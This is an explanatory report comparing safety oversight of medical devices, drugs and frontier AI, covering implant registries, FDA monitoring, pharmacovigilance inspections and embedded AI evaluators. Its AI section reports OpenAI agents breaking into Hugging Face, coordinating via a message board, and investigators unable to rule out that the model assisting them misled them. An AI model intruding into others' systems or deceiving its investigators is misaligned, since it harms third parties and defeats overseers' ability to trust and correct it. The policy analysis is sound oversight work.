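| October 2007 | The registry reports a higher than expected revision rate, and Australia's regulator alerts other countries |
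| May 2008 | 15 surgeons have abandoned the implant and 16 plan to continue |
| October 2008 | The registry flags the ASR XL when surgeons use it with one type of stem |
| October 2009 | The registry flags the ASR XL with any stem |
| December 2009 | Johnson & Johnson removes both versions from the Australian market |
| August 2010 | DePuy recalls both versions worldwide |

The worldwide recall came 34 months after the Australian alert. Ardaugh and colleagues say the FDA cleared the ASR XL in July 2008, nine months after that alert. American surgeons had been using the ASR XL since about 2005, so the 2008 clearance probably covered a later version.

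Other resurfacing implants also demand skill, but they did much better than the ASR. This is evidence against blaming surgeons' technique, as the offer of more training implicitly did. Within five years, surgeons had revised 10.9% of ASR resurfacings and 4% of all the others, according to figures quoted in *Long-Term Outcomes of Articular Surface Replacement (ASR) Implant in Hip Arthroplasty*. For the ASR XL, the registry of England and Wales found a five-year revision rate of about 13%, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements.

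A surgeon who had implanted 20 ASR XL hips would expect two or three revisions in five years, compared with fewer than one for 20 average hips. The surgeon could easily attribute the extra revisions to bad luck, especially if some patients went to another surgeon for the second operation. The registry can add up such cases from every hospital.

Graves (2011), in *What is happening with hip replacement?*, estimated that 93,000 people worldwide had received an ASR implant, only about 6% of them in Australia. He credits the registry with sharply reducing the implant's use there. He ran the registry, but the Senate's timeline supports his claim. But a registry can't make surgeons or regulators act. The Canberra Times reported that in one year Australian surgeons implanted 2,700 hips from brands that were failing at twice the normal rate. The registry had identified more than half of those products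 at least two years earlier.

In 2011 the FDA ordered makers of metal-on-metal hip implants to study their products in patients. By July 2012 it had approved study plans for only 24 of the 104 products with active orders, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012).

### PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had European certification for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. Between 300,000 and 400,000 women in about 65 countries received PIP implants.

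The German certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected PIP's factory repeatedly but didn't discover the fraud. It announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland's job was mainly to check the design file and the quality system, and both described the approved gel. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certification bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, although they had to act on evidence that a device might not comply.

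French government inspectors found the unapproved gel in March 2010, after reports of ruptures increased. A British expert review led by Bruce Keogh later estimated that 15% to 30% of PIP implants failed within ten years, compared with 10% to 14% for other brands. It found no evidence that the gel was toxic in the long term.

Analysts could have detected the excess ruptures without knowing what was in the implants, but they would have needed to know how many women had each brand. Britain set up a breast implant registry in 1993 and closed it in 2006, largely because too few women consented to take part. Even a complete registry would have missed some ruptures, since many cause no symptoms and show up only on a scan.

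### Pelvic mesh

Surgeons use plastic mesh to support the bladder in women who leak urine. They also used it to treat prolapse, in which pelvic organs slip out of place. The mesh can cut into nearby tissue and cause lasting pain. Because tissue grows through it, surgeons often can't remove it completely.

The US history of mesh shows the weakness of clearing a device because it is similar to an earlier one. The FDA cleared a sling called ProteGen in 1996, and its maker recalled it in 1999 because of complications. Before the recall, the FDA had cleared another sling based on its similarity to ProteGen. Heneghan and colleagues (2017) traced 61 mesh products for prolapse back to ProteGen and a surgical mesh from 1985. Randomised trials of the products appeared a median of five years after clearance.

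In 2008 the FDA said that serious complications were rare with surgical mesh implanted through the vagina. In 2011, after 2,874 more reports in three years, it said they were not rare when the mesh was used to repair prolapse, and in 2019 it ordered the last manufacturers to stop selling mesh for that operation.

In Britain, a review chaired by Baroness Cumberlege spent two years hearing from patients harmed by mesh and two medicines. Many women said doctors had dismissed their pain as normal or imaginary. Her report, *First Do No Harm* (2020), called the health system "disjointed, siloed, unresponsive and defensive". It found that nobody knew how many women had received mesh or how many had been harmed by it, and recommended a database to record every implanted device, along with the patient and the surgeon.

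Researchers had to estimate the harm from hospital records. Keltie and colleagues (2017) studied about 92,000 women in England who had mesh implanted for incontinence, and found that 9.8% had a recorded complication within five years. A 2018 study of a similar group found that surgeons had removed some or all of the mesh from 3.3% within nine years. A registry that counted only repeat operations would therefore have missed most of the complications, including pain that women reported only to their family doctor.

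A registry's usefulness thus depends on which outcomes it records and what it publishes. *Quality and Utility of European Cardiovascular and Orthopaedic Registries* found that only 31% of the orthopaedic registries it reviewed published how they identify unusually poor results. None of the cardiovascular registries published such findings for individual implants.

### Reports the public couldn't see

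From the late 1990s, the FDA let some device makers report well-known problems in periodic summaries instead of one by one. This programme, alternative summary reporting, saved the agency from reading thousands of similar reports, but it kept the summaries out of MAUDE, the FDA's public device database.

In March 2019, Kaiser Health News revealed that makers had reported at least 1.1 million incidents since 2016 to a hidden FDA database instead of MAUDE, the public one. Surgical staplers, which close wounds inside the body, had 84 public reports of injuries or malfunctions in 2016 and nearly 10,000 malfunction reports in the hidden database. A surgeon who looked up staplers in MAUDE would have had good reason to think they rarely failed. The FDA ended the hidden reporting programme that year and released the old data, which covered about 5.7 million incidents since 1999.

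The FDA still lets makers of many devices report malfunctions in summary form, but those summaries are public and can't cover deaths or serious injuries. Summaries save work when a problem is familiar, but they give less detail to anyone checking whether the problem has changed.

### Europe and Britain tighten their rules

The EU's device regulation, which has applied since May 2021, was partly a response to PIP. Certification bodies must now visit factories unannounced at least once every five years. Manufacturers must have a plan for collecting and analysing evidence after sale, and must keep gathering clinical data on how patients fare or justify not doing so. Makers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write periodic safety reports.

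Trend reporting is the duty most relevant to harms that look minor individually. The manufacturer sets an expected level for non-serious incidents and known side effects. It must tell regulators if their frequency or severity rises significantly and could upset the device's benefit-risk balance. If an infusion pump normally gives 10 false alarms per 1,000 days of use and a software update raises that to 15, the manufacturer might have to report the increase even though no single alarm requires a report.

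The EU's shared device database, EUDAMED, is years late. Companies have had to use four of its six parts since 28 May 2026, but not the part for incident reports. Researchers who want manufacturers' safety notices still have to search national websites. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) collected them from 18 countries and found 686 relevant notices, or 179 after removing duplicates.

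In December 2025 the European Commission proposed simplifying the regulation, in part because companies complained of cost and delay. The changes would remove the five-year limit on certificates and require some safety reports less often. The proposal needs approval from the European Parliament and the member states.

Great Britain's new rules took effect on 16 June 2025. They resemble the EU's and require a surveillance plan, periodic safety reports, trend reporting and faster reports of serious incidents. They apply only to devices supplied from that date, so they don't cover millions of older implants.

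### Devices that contain AI

Nearly all AI-enabled devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. Ong, Ning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models* that the FDA has cleared some of them based on predicates that didn't use machine learning. A chain of predicates can therefore lead from ordinary software to AI without a clinical trial.

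Few reports follow once an AI device is on the market. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports in MAUDE between 2010 and 2023 on 823 AI devices. Two products, one that identifies microbes and one that measures blood sugar, accounted for 594 of them, possibly because their makers reported more carefully. A patient monitoring system had only two reports, but both were for failing to send emergency alerts.

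The reports contain little information about the AI. None gave the location of the event, and 73% left out whether the reporter was a health professional, compared with 43% for devices in general. In both reports classed as deaths, the family or the company said the device was not involved. Some "malfunctions" were users' mistakes, such as using an expired test strip. In another case, heart software appeared to miss a patient's disease, but the company blamed one of its own analysts.

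Some failures can't be detected from a report on one patient. If software estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are far too high. Babic and colleagues suggest that makers report every quarter on changes to their training data and to the conditions in which hospitals use the software, and that they test its performance in different groups of patients.

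Recalls show that some problems come to light. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 AI devices accounted for 182 recalls, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43.4% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, about double the share reported for 510(k) devices generally. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the FDA could not confirm the numbers.

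The early recalls are less alarming than they sound, because 96.6% of the devices had none in their first year and some devices had several recalls. Many devices were also too new to have had a late recall, which raises the share of early ones. But the study left out software fixes that companies didn't label as recalls.

In that study, devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in their raw numbers, with makers recalling 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After they adjusted for other differences, the link was weaker and the data were compatible with no effect.

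Ren and colleagues also looked for warnings before recalls. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices in their data, they found no matching report in MAUDE or notice on the European websites. They searched by product name and may have missed some warnings, but about half of the recalls apparently followed problems that did not appear in these public sources.

A likely reason is that errors by medical software look like errors people already make. If a radiologist using AI misses a tumour, colleagues will probably see an ordinary missed diagnosis, much as doctors saw ordinary heart attacks in patients on Vioxx. Ong and colleagues describe a related problem with AI scribes, which write up consultations. A detail the scribe invents can pass from one set of notes into the next until nobody can tell where it came from.

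Suppose radiologists using a piece of software miss 10% of cancers, and an update raises that to 12%. A hospital that sees 100 cancers a year would have 12 misses instead of 10, and nobody would notice. Across 100 such hospitals there would be 1,200 misses instead of 1,000, far more than chance would explain. To detect the increase, hospitals would have to record which software version each radiologist used and link it to later diagnoses, as the hip registry links implants to revisions. The combined figures wouldn't show whether the software had become less accurate or radiologists had begun to trust it too much, but they would justify comparing the new version with the old one on the same scans.

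## Should the body that approved a product also monitor it?

In the United States, the FDA clears radiology software for hospitals and would also decide what to do if an update made it less accurate. Most countries likewise combine approval and monitoring in one regulator. Since the painkiller Vioxx was withdrawn in 2004 over heart risks, critics of the FDA have argued that officials who approved a product should not be the ones to judge whether it is too dangerous to keep on sale.

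### Two ways to get the decision wrong

An official who finds serious harm in a drug may be exposing their own mistake. In the rosiglitazone example, removing the drug would prevent 210 heart attacks if the signal was real but do as much harm as 20, so p, the probability that it was real, had to exceed about 10%. Suppose the officials who approved the drug also dread the embarrassment, and give it as much weight as another 100 heart attacks. They will now act only when

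p × 210 > 20 + 100

or when p is above 57%. They needn't be dishonest. Someone who judged a drug safe two years ago will easily find flaws in a study that disagrees.

A separate safety body could make the opposite mistake. If it hears only about harms, and nobody blames it when patients lose a useful drug, it may leave out the 20 and want to remove the drug at almost any p. It would also need its own specialists, even though the reviewers who approved the drug have already spent months reading the trial data. And if the two bodies disagreed, doctors wouldn't know whose advice to follow.

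An approver's incentive to defend its decision has limits, because officials who ignore a signal risk a worse scandal later.

### The FDA's two offices

Within the FDA's drug centre, the Office of New Drugs reviews applications and the Office of Surveillance and Epidemiology studies drugs already on sale. When Vioxx was on the market, surveillance staff such as David Graham could recommend a warning or withdrawal, but the Office of New Drugs decided whether to act.

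After Vioxx, the FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government on health, to examine the drug safety system. The trade magazine MM&M reported that the institute's 2006 report described "fierce disagreements" between the two offices. The published version, *The Future of Drug Safety* (2007), says new-drug reviewers were mainly responsible for assessing safety before approval, while the role of surveillance staff varied between review teams.

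Surveillance staff also had little money. In 2006 the FDA had $1.6 million for drug safety studies using outside health records, and expected only $900,000 the next year. The agency couldn't fully fund a high-priority study of whether drugs for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder harm the heart. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention spent $13 million in 2004 on a similar programme for vaccines alone.

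The Institute's committee recommended that the two offices share authority over safety decisions after approval and that someone from the surveillance office join every review team, according to the National Academies, the Institute's parent body. The committee wanted the FDA to weigh a drug's risks and benefits throughout the drug's life, so it did not ask for a separate agency. But it thought a separate safety centre might become necessary if its reforms fell short, according to Pink Sheet's *FDA Drug Safety Reforms Not Enough To Fix Problems, IoM Committee Says*.

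The FDA adopted only part of this. Citeline's *FDA's Selective Response to the IoM Drug Safety Report* says the agency claimed to follow most of the 25 recommendations but departed from them in several respects. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, the FDA planned to give surveillance staff a clear role in reviews, label changes and requests for studies. That role fell short of joint authority. In 2009 the two offices signed an agreement meant to give surveillance staff an equal voice on serious safety issues. Pink Sheet reports that the FDA blamed a lack of funding for the delay in giving those staff more responsibility, but Congress's audit office rejected that explanation.

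In 2005 Senators Charles Grassley and Christopher Dodd proposed splitting monitoring from approval by creating a separate centre for drugs already on sale, inside the FDA but reporting directly to its head. Their bill did not pass. In 2007 Congress instead gave the FDA new powers to order studies and label changes, which removed one reason for a split. The Institute's preference for keeping the work together probably also counted against a split.

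### Fees and deadlines

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees for reviewing their applications, and the agency has promised to decide on most of them by a deadline. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008, the goal was to decide on 90% of applications within ten months, or six for priority drugs. Fees then covered about half of the $680 million cost of new-drug reviews.

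A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, so the fee doesn't buy approval. But the FDA negotiates the programme's terms with the industry every five years, and AI Now Institute's *What can we learn from the FDA model for AI regulation?* warns that companies gain leverage because the FDA has to account to them for its budget. For the first ten years, the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring approved drugs. In 2002, Congress let it spend some of the money on monitoring recently approved drugs, and in 2007 it removed the limit on how recent the approval had to be.

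In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, the Harvard political scientist who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later. The FDA said it couldn't reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, FDA official Douglas Throckmorton objected that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline.

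Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings, but said the FDA had missed some too. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, in his corrected figures, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5% of 226 other drugs.

Those percentages represent about 13 and 11 drugs. If five of the 13 were errors, the 15% would fall to 9% and chance could easily explain the remaining gap, so a dispute over a few warnings mattered. The two sides must also have counted deadlines differently, since only 28% of the drugs in Carpenter's data fell near one.

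*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012) found the same pattern in a larger analysis of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. Compared with other drugs, those approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later boxed warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Withdrawals are very rare, so the second ratio depends on very few drugs.

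Review deadlines probably do contribute to later safety problems, though no study could assign deadlines at random. Difficult drugs might take longer to review and so be approved closer to the deadline, but this is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The comparison group included drugs approved after the deadline, which were presumably difficult too. Carpenter and colleagues still found a link when they made the comparison with drugs that had taken a similar time to review before deadlines existed. Downing and colleagues also found about 1.9 times as many safety events among drugs approved near a deadline.

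When the FDA misses a review deadline, everyone can see it and the agency can lose funding, but the harm from a rushed approval may take years to appear. The Institute of Medicine therefore wanted Congress to add safety goals to the user-fee law, so that the agency would have targets for monitoring as well as approval.

### The Dutch arrangement

The Netherlands separates the search for harms from the decision about how to respond. An independent foundation called Lareb collects and analyses reports of suspected drug reactions. It sends signals of possible harm to the Medicines Evaluation Board, which approves drugs and decides whether to change a label or withdraw a product. Lareb also publishes these signals, so outsiders can ask the board why it has not acted on one. The EU's separation is weaker because the committee that assesses safety, PRAC, and the committee that recommends approvals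 both belong to the EMA.

This arrangement is probably better than either a single office or two rival regulators. The board still has to weigh benefits against harms. People with no approval to defend can publicly challenge its estimate of the risk, but they can't make the board act.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

A frontier AI developer usually builds a model, decides whether to release it and monitors it afterwards. Drug companies monitor their own products too, but they must report to a regulator that can take those products off the market. Outside investigators of AI incidents have mostly worked at the developer's invitation.

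After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research. They published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the terms of the investigation in detail. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, after the company invited them back twice. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They spoke to nine researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of what agents had done and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board.

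The inquiry covered seven questions, mainly about what the agents did and why. It did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators couldn't run the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important.

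The return visits changed the findings. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the last visit, the company gave them 1,196, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. A sample chosen for signs of a known problem can easily miss others, so investigators should be able to choose their own samples.

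Nobody could have read all that material in six days, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also powered about 5% of the agents involved. The model made errors, and the investigators could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

METR says a full investigation would require the ability to run every model involved, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In US aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the agency that certifies aircraft, can investigate without being invited. It can demand evidence and publish its findings, but it can't ground a plane.

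### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Such evaluators can examine models during training and internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

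More than 100 researchers, practitioners and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They said evaluators should control what they write, have no other significant business with the developer, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

Anthropic's first choice, the consultancy Accenture, seems to fail the test that an evaluator should have no other business with the company it evaluates. The two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR is a more independent choice. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving METR employee-like access and that METR will publish its results.

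Control over publication was harder to settle. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish. It reserves the right to approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it removes confidential information but does not seek to approve the full text.

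OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens Goodfire's role to contract work.

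Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

Critics say this falls well short of an employee's access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, and that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

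Employees may also be afraid to talk to outside evaluators. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whatever the reason, the dismissals could discourage the candour that evaluators need.

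### Who appoints, pays, publishes and decides

| Arrangement | Who chooses the monitor | Who pays | Who controls publication | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | Government | Taxpayers and drug companies | FDA | FDA |
| Hugging Face inquiry | OpenAI | Investigators, with free model access from OpenAI | Investigators, subject to OpenAI's redactions | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's evaluators | Anthropic | Anthropic pays Accenture; nonprofits in pilot talks would fund themselves | METR for its own results; Anthropic may approve new firms' reports | Anthropic |
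| OpenAI's assessors | OpenAI | No common rule | Assessors, subject to redactions and limits on staff interviews | OpenAI |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | Left open | Each company |

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. The companies that signed it agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, and OpenAI presents its November programme partly as a way of keeping that promise, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

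California has begun to set rules for AI auditors. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 sets up a state register of auditors with standards for their independence. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes both laws but doesn't mention any power for auditors to block a release. Illinois also has an audit law.

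State standards could rule out auditors with obvious conflicts of interest, but a developer that chooses among approved auditors can still pick a lenient one. The re-analysis of the RECORD trial avoided part of this problem because the FDA ordered the work and decided what to do with the results, although GSK paid for it. An evaluator inside an AI company has no such agency to act on its findings. If the evaluator finds a serious danger, the developer can still release the model, and Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that evaluations may achieve little if developers give the findings little weight.

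## How do manufacturers answer for safety between incidents?

European drug regulators require each company to run its own safety system, put one named person in charge of it and review the evidence on its drugs at fixed dates. Inspectors check whether the system works, but regulators don't station evaluators inside companies. Some AI developers have adopted parts of this arrangement, and EU and Californian laws now require other parts.

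### The qualified person

A company that sells medicines in the EU must always have a qualified person responsible for pharmacovigilance (QPPV). The QPPV must be an individual, not a firm, and must live and work in the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. The company gives regulators the QPPV's name and contact details, and regulators can call the QPPV at any hour. A deputy takes over when the QPPV is ill or on holiday.

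EU guidance, in the version adopted by Romania's National Agency for Medicines and Medical Devices (2013), requires the QPPV to have theoretical and practical knowledge of drug safety work. The QPPV must also have expertise in medicine, pharmaceutical science, epidemiology and biostatistics, or access to people who have it. The QPPV doesn't have to be a doctor, but if they have no basic medical training, the company must provide a medically trained person to assist them and must document the arrangement.

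Much of the guidance concerns what the QPPV can see and do. The company must give the QPPV new safety concerns, trial results and relevant data from its business partners. If a regulator calls on a Saturday night to ask how many reports of liver failure the company holds on one of its drugs, the QPPV must be able to get the answer from the database, even if that means phoning a database specialist at home. The QPPV can also change the safety system and should be able to trigger an audit. If the company plans to buy another firm's products, it should tell the QPPV early, because it will have to take over monitoring those products' safety.

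The QPPV has more authority over the safety system than over the product. The QPPV contributes to decisions about warnings and restrictions but cannot withdraw a drug. At Merck, a QPPV with this authority would have seen the heart attacks in the VIGOR trial, but could not have made the company abandon its theory that naproxen explained them. A company can hire an outside contractor as its QPPV, and one person can serve several companies if they can do all the work.

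Under the guidance, the company always keeps ultimate responsibility. Whether prosecutors can also charge the QPPV depends on national law and the breach. In Britain, breaking the rules on periodic safety reports is a criminal offence. The usual penalty for breaching drug monitoring rules is a fine, but courts can impose up to two years in prison for a few breaches.

### The master file and the inspectors

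The QPPV has authority over the pharmacovigilance system master file, which describes the company's safety system. The file shows where staff collect and assess reports, which databases they use, how they check their work and which tasks contractors do. Its annexes list the products covered, the contracts, the audits and measures of performance, such as the share of reports sent on time. If an audit finds a serious weakness, the company must record it in the file and can remove the note only after fixing the problem. The company must send a regulator a copy within seven days of a request.

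According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module III* (2014), the lead inspectors for medicines approved through the agency come from the country where the company keeps the file. Inspectors visit some companies routinely, choosing them by risk, and others because something has gone wrong. A company might be inspected for reporting late, suspending a drug without telling regulators beforehand, or announcing a safety concern to the public before telling them. Most visits are announced, but inspectors can arrive without notice if a warning would defeat the purpose, as it did at the PIP breast implant factory.

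The inspectors usually pick a few products and trace information about them through the company. They might take one patient's phone call and check when staff recorded it, how they coded it and whether it reached EudraVigilance in time. They grade each weakness they find:

- A critical finding is a fundamental weakness that harms the whole safety system or patients, could endanger public health, or seriously breaks the law.
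- A major finding is a significant weakness that could have such effects.
- A minor finding is one that inspectors don't expect to have them.

In 2024, EU inspectors carried out 59 inspections of this kind, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Annual report of the Pharmacovigilance Inspectors' Working Group for 2024* (2025). The report gives grades for findings only from the ten inspections that the agency's medicines committee requested. Those ten produced 87 findings, of which 29 were major, 58 minor and none critical. The most common problems were in handling reports of adverse reactions.

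The *Pharmacovigilance Inspection Metrics Report* (2023) from Britain's MHRA covers 32 inspections between April 2021 and March 2022, which produced 6 critical, 72 major and 91 minor findings. Every inspection produced at least two findings. Four of the 14 inspections prompted by earlier problems or intelligence led to a critical finding, compared with two of the 18 routine ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that earlier problems and intelligence helped inspectors decide where to look, and that routine visits still caught serious problems nobody had flagged.

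The grade inspectors give a failure can depend on the company's history. They graded one company's failure to submit periodic reports for two active substances as major. When they returned, reports for four substances were missing, and they graded this as critical. At another company, packs still contained old leaflets long after the six months allowed for replacing them, so patients weren't given important new warnings that the regulator had approved.

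### 80,000 unread reports at Roche

In 2012 British inspectors at the Swiss drug company Roche's site in Welwyn found 80,000 reports that nobody had assessed for suspected adverse reactions. The reports came from a patient support programme that Roche sponsored in the United States, and 15,161 of them concerned deaths, according to Medical Xpress' *Roche probed over faulty drug-safety reporting* (2012). RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, also mentions 23,000 suspected reactions and 600 events from clinical trials.

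Many people in such a programme are seriously ill, and some would die whatever they took, so these figures don't show that Roche's drugs killed anyone. Drug Discovery News reported that Roche also gave a lower number of deaths than the EMA. But someone had to read the reports to find out which ones mattered, and the EU's 15-day deadline for serious reactions left little time to do it.

Staff in a support programme talk to patients about deliveries, insurance or how to take a drug. If a patient mentions in passing that she spent last week in hospital, the call becomes a possible safety report, though neither person thinks of it as one. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module I* (2012), then a consultation draft, therefore advised companies to consider training their sales, marketing and legal staff as well as their drug safety staff.

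To find the backlog, somebody had to examine how the company handled information. The reports weren't in EudraVigilance, so searching it wouldn't have revealed the backlog, and neither would retesting the drugs. Van Bael & Bellis' *Roche Avoids Sanctions under EU Penalties Regulation* (2017), a law firm's note, describes the inspection as routine and says it also found problems with safety information from market research.

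The official response took more than five years:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2012 | The EMA announces the findings and demands a plan to assess the reports |
| October 2012 | It opens an infringement procedure covering 19 medicines, at the European Commission's request |
| April 2014 | It completes its first report |
| July 2015 | The Commission sends the file back for further inquiries |
| July 2016 | The EMA sends its final report |
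| December 2017 | The Commission closes the case |

Most of these dates come from the European Medicines Agency's *European Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche*, which also quotes the company as accepting all the inspection findings. The Commission could have fined Roche up to 5% of its EU turnover for the previous year, which would be up to €500 million for a company with EU sales of €10 billion. It imposed no penalty (European Commission, *Commission closes infringement procedure against Roche without penalty*, 2017).

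The Commission was satisfied that Roche had corrected its system and that there was no risk to public health. Van Bael & Bellis welcomed this as a sign that the penalties exist to improve compliance. That view has some merit, since a company that expects a huge fine may resist inspectors. But this was the first case under the penalties law, and Roche hadn't volunteered the problem. Another company could reasonably decide to wait for inspectors to find its backlog and then pay only for clearing it. A moderate fine, reduced for cooperation, would have given companies a stronger reason to look for such problems before inspectors do.

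### What goes into a periodic report

Inspectors check how a company handles evidence, and the company explains what it thinks the evidence means in a periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER). The report's format comes from E2C(R2), a 2012 guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) revised its rules to match in December 2013, according to its *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Introductory cover note* (2025).

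Earlier periodic reports concentrated on harms discovered since the previous report. In a Periodic Benefit-Risk Evaluation Report (PBRER), the company must also reassess everything known about the drug, including its benefits. This makes it harder for a company to dismiss five worrying studies one at a time, as Topol accused Merck of doing.

Each report has a cut-off date, called the **data lock point**. The company includes what it had received by that date and has 70 days to write the report, or 90 if the report covers more than a year. Important information that arrives during writing goes in a separate section. Without a fixed date, a company could choose one just before an unfavourable trial result.

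**Exposure.** The company estimates how many people have used the drug, both since the last report and since launch, usually from sales figures. If it sold 73 million tablets and patients take one a day, that makes 200,000 patient-years of use. With 40 reports of liver injury, the reporting rate is 2 per 10,000 patient-years. If most patients actually take two tablets a day, exposure is closer to 100,000 patient-years and the rate is closer to 4. The company therefore has to explain its assumptions and, where it can, break the figures down by age, sex, dose and region.

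A table lists each safety signal as new, ongoing or closed, with the dates, the source of the evidence and what the company did. A closed signal may have turned out to be a real risk, a possible risk that needs watching, or a false alarm. A later reader can see when the company first knew of a problem and why it stopped investigating.

**Benefits.** The company summarises how well the drug works and adds any new evidence, including evidence that it works less well than the original trials suggested.

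**Integrated conclusion.** The company then weighs the benefits against the risks for each approved use. Suppose that among 10,000 patients treated for a year, a drug prevents 80 strokes and causes 20 serious bleeds, and the company has now confirmed that the drug also causes 4 cases of liver failure. If these outcomes are about equally bad, the drug is still clearly worthwhile, because it prevents 80 and causes 24. But among patients at low risk of stroke, it might prevent only 15 strokes while still causing 24 harms, and so do more harm than good. The right response might be to stop recommending the drug for low-risk patients, a conclusion the company could not reach from a list of harms alone.

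The guideline doesn't require a formula, because companies and regulators have to judge how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed. The company writes the conclusion, so it can still present a weak case persuasively.

### How often, and what regulators can do

By default, a company in the EU reports every six months until two years after it first puts the drug on sale, every year for the next two years, and every three years after that. Regulators can ask for a report at any time. They can also set a different interval for a particular substance, and for some old, familiar drugs the interval is ten years or more. In the US, the default is every three months for three years and then once a year, though the FDA accepts reports in the international format.

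On the EU's default timetable, a drug sold for as long as Vioxx would need six reports. In the one with data to November 2000, Merck would have had to consider VIGOR together with all the earlier trials. It would probably have repeated its argument about naproxen, but it would have had to do so in writing, alongside the other evidence and its own estimate of how many people were taking the drug, and assessors could have asked for more information.

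When several companies sell the same substance, the EU gives them a common data lock point and assesses their reports together. A lead assessor has 60 days to write a report, companies and other countries have 30 days to comment, and the assessor has another 15 days to revise it. PRAC then makes a recommendation, and regulators leave the drug's authorisation as it is, change its terms, suspend it or revoke it. A change usually means new wording in the product information.

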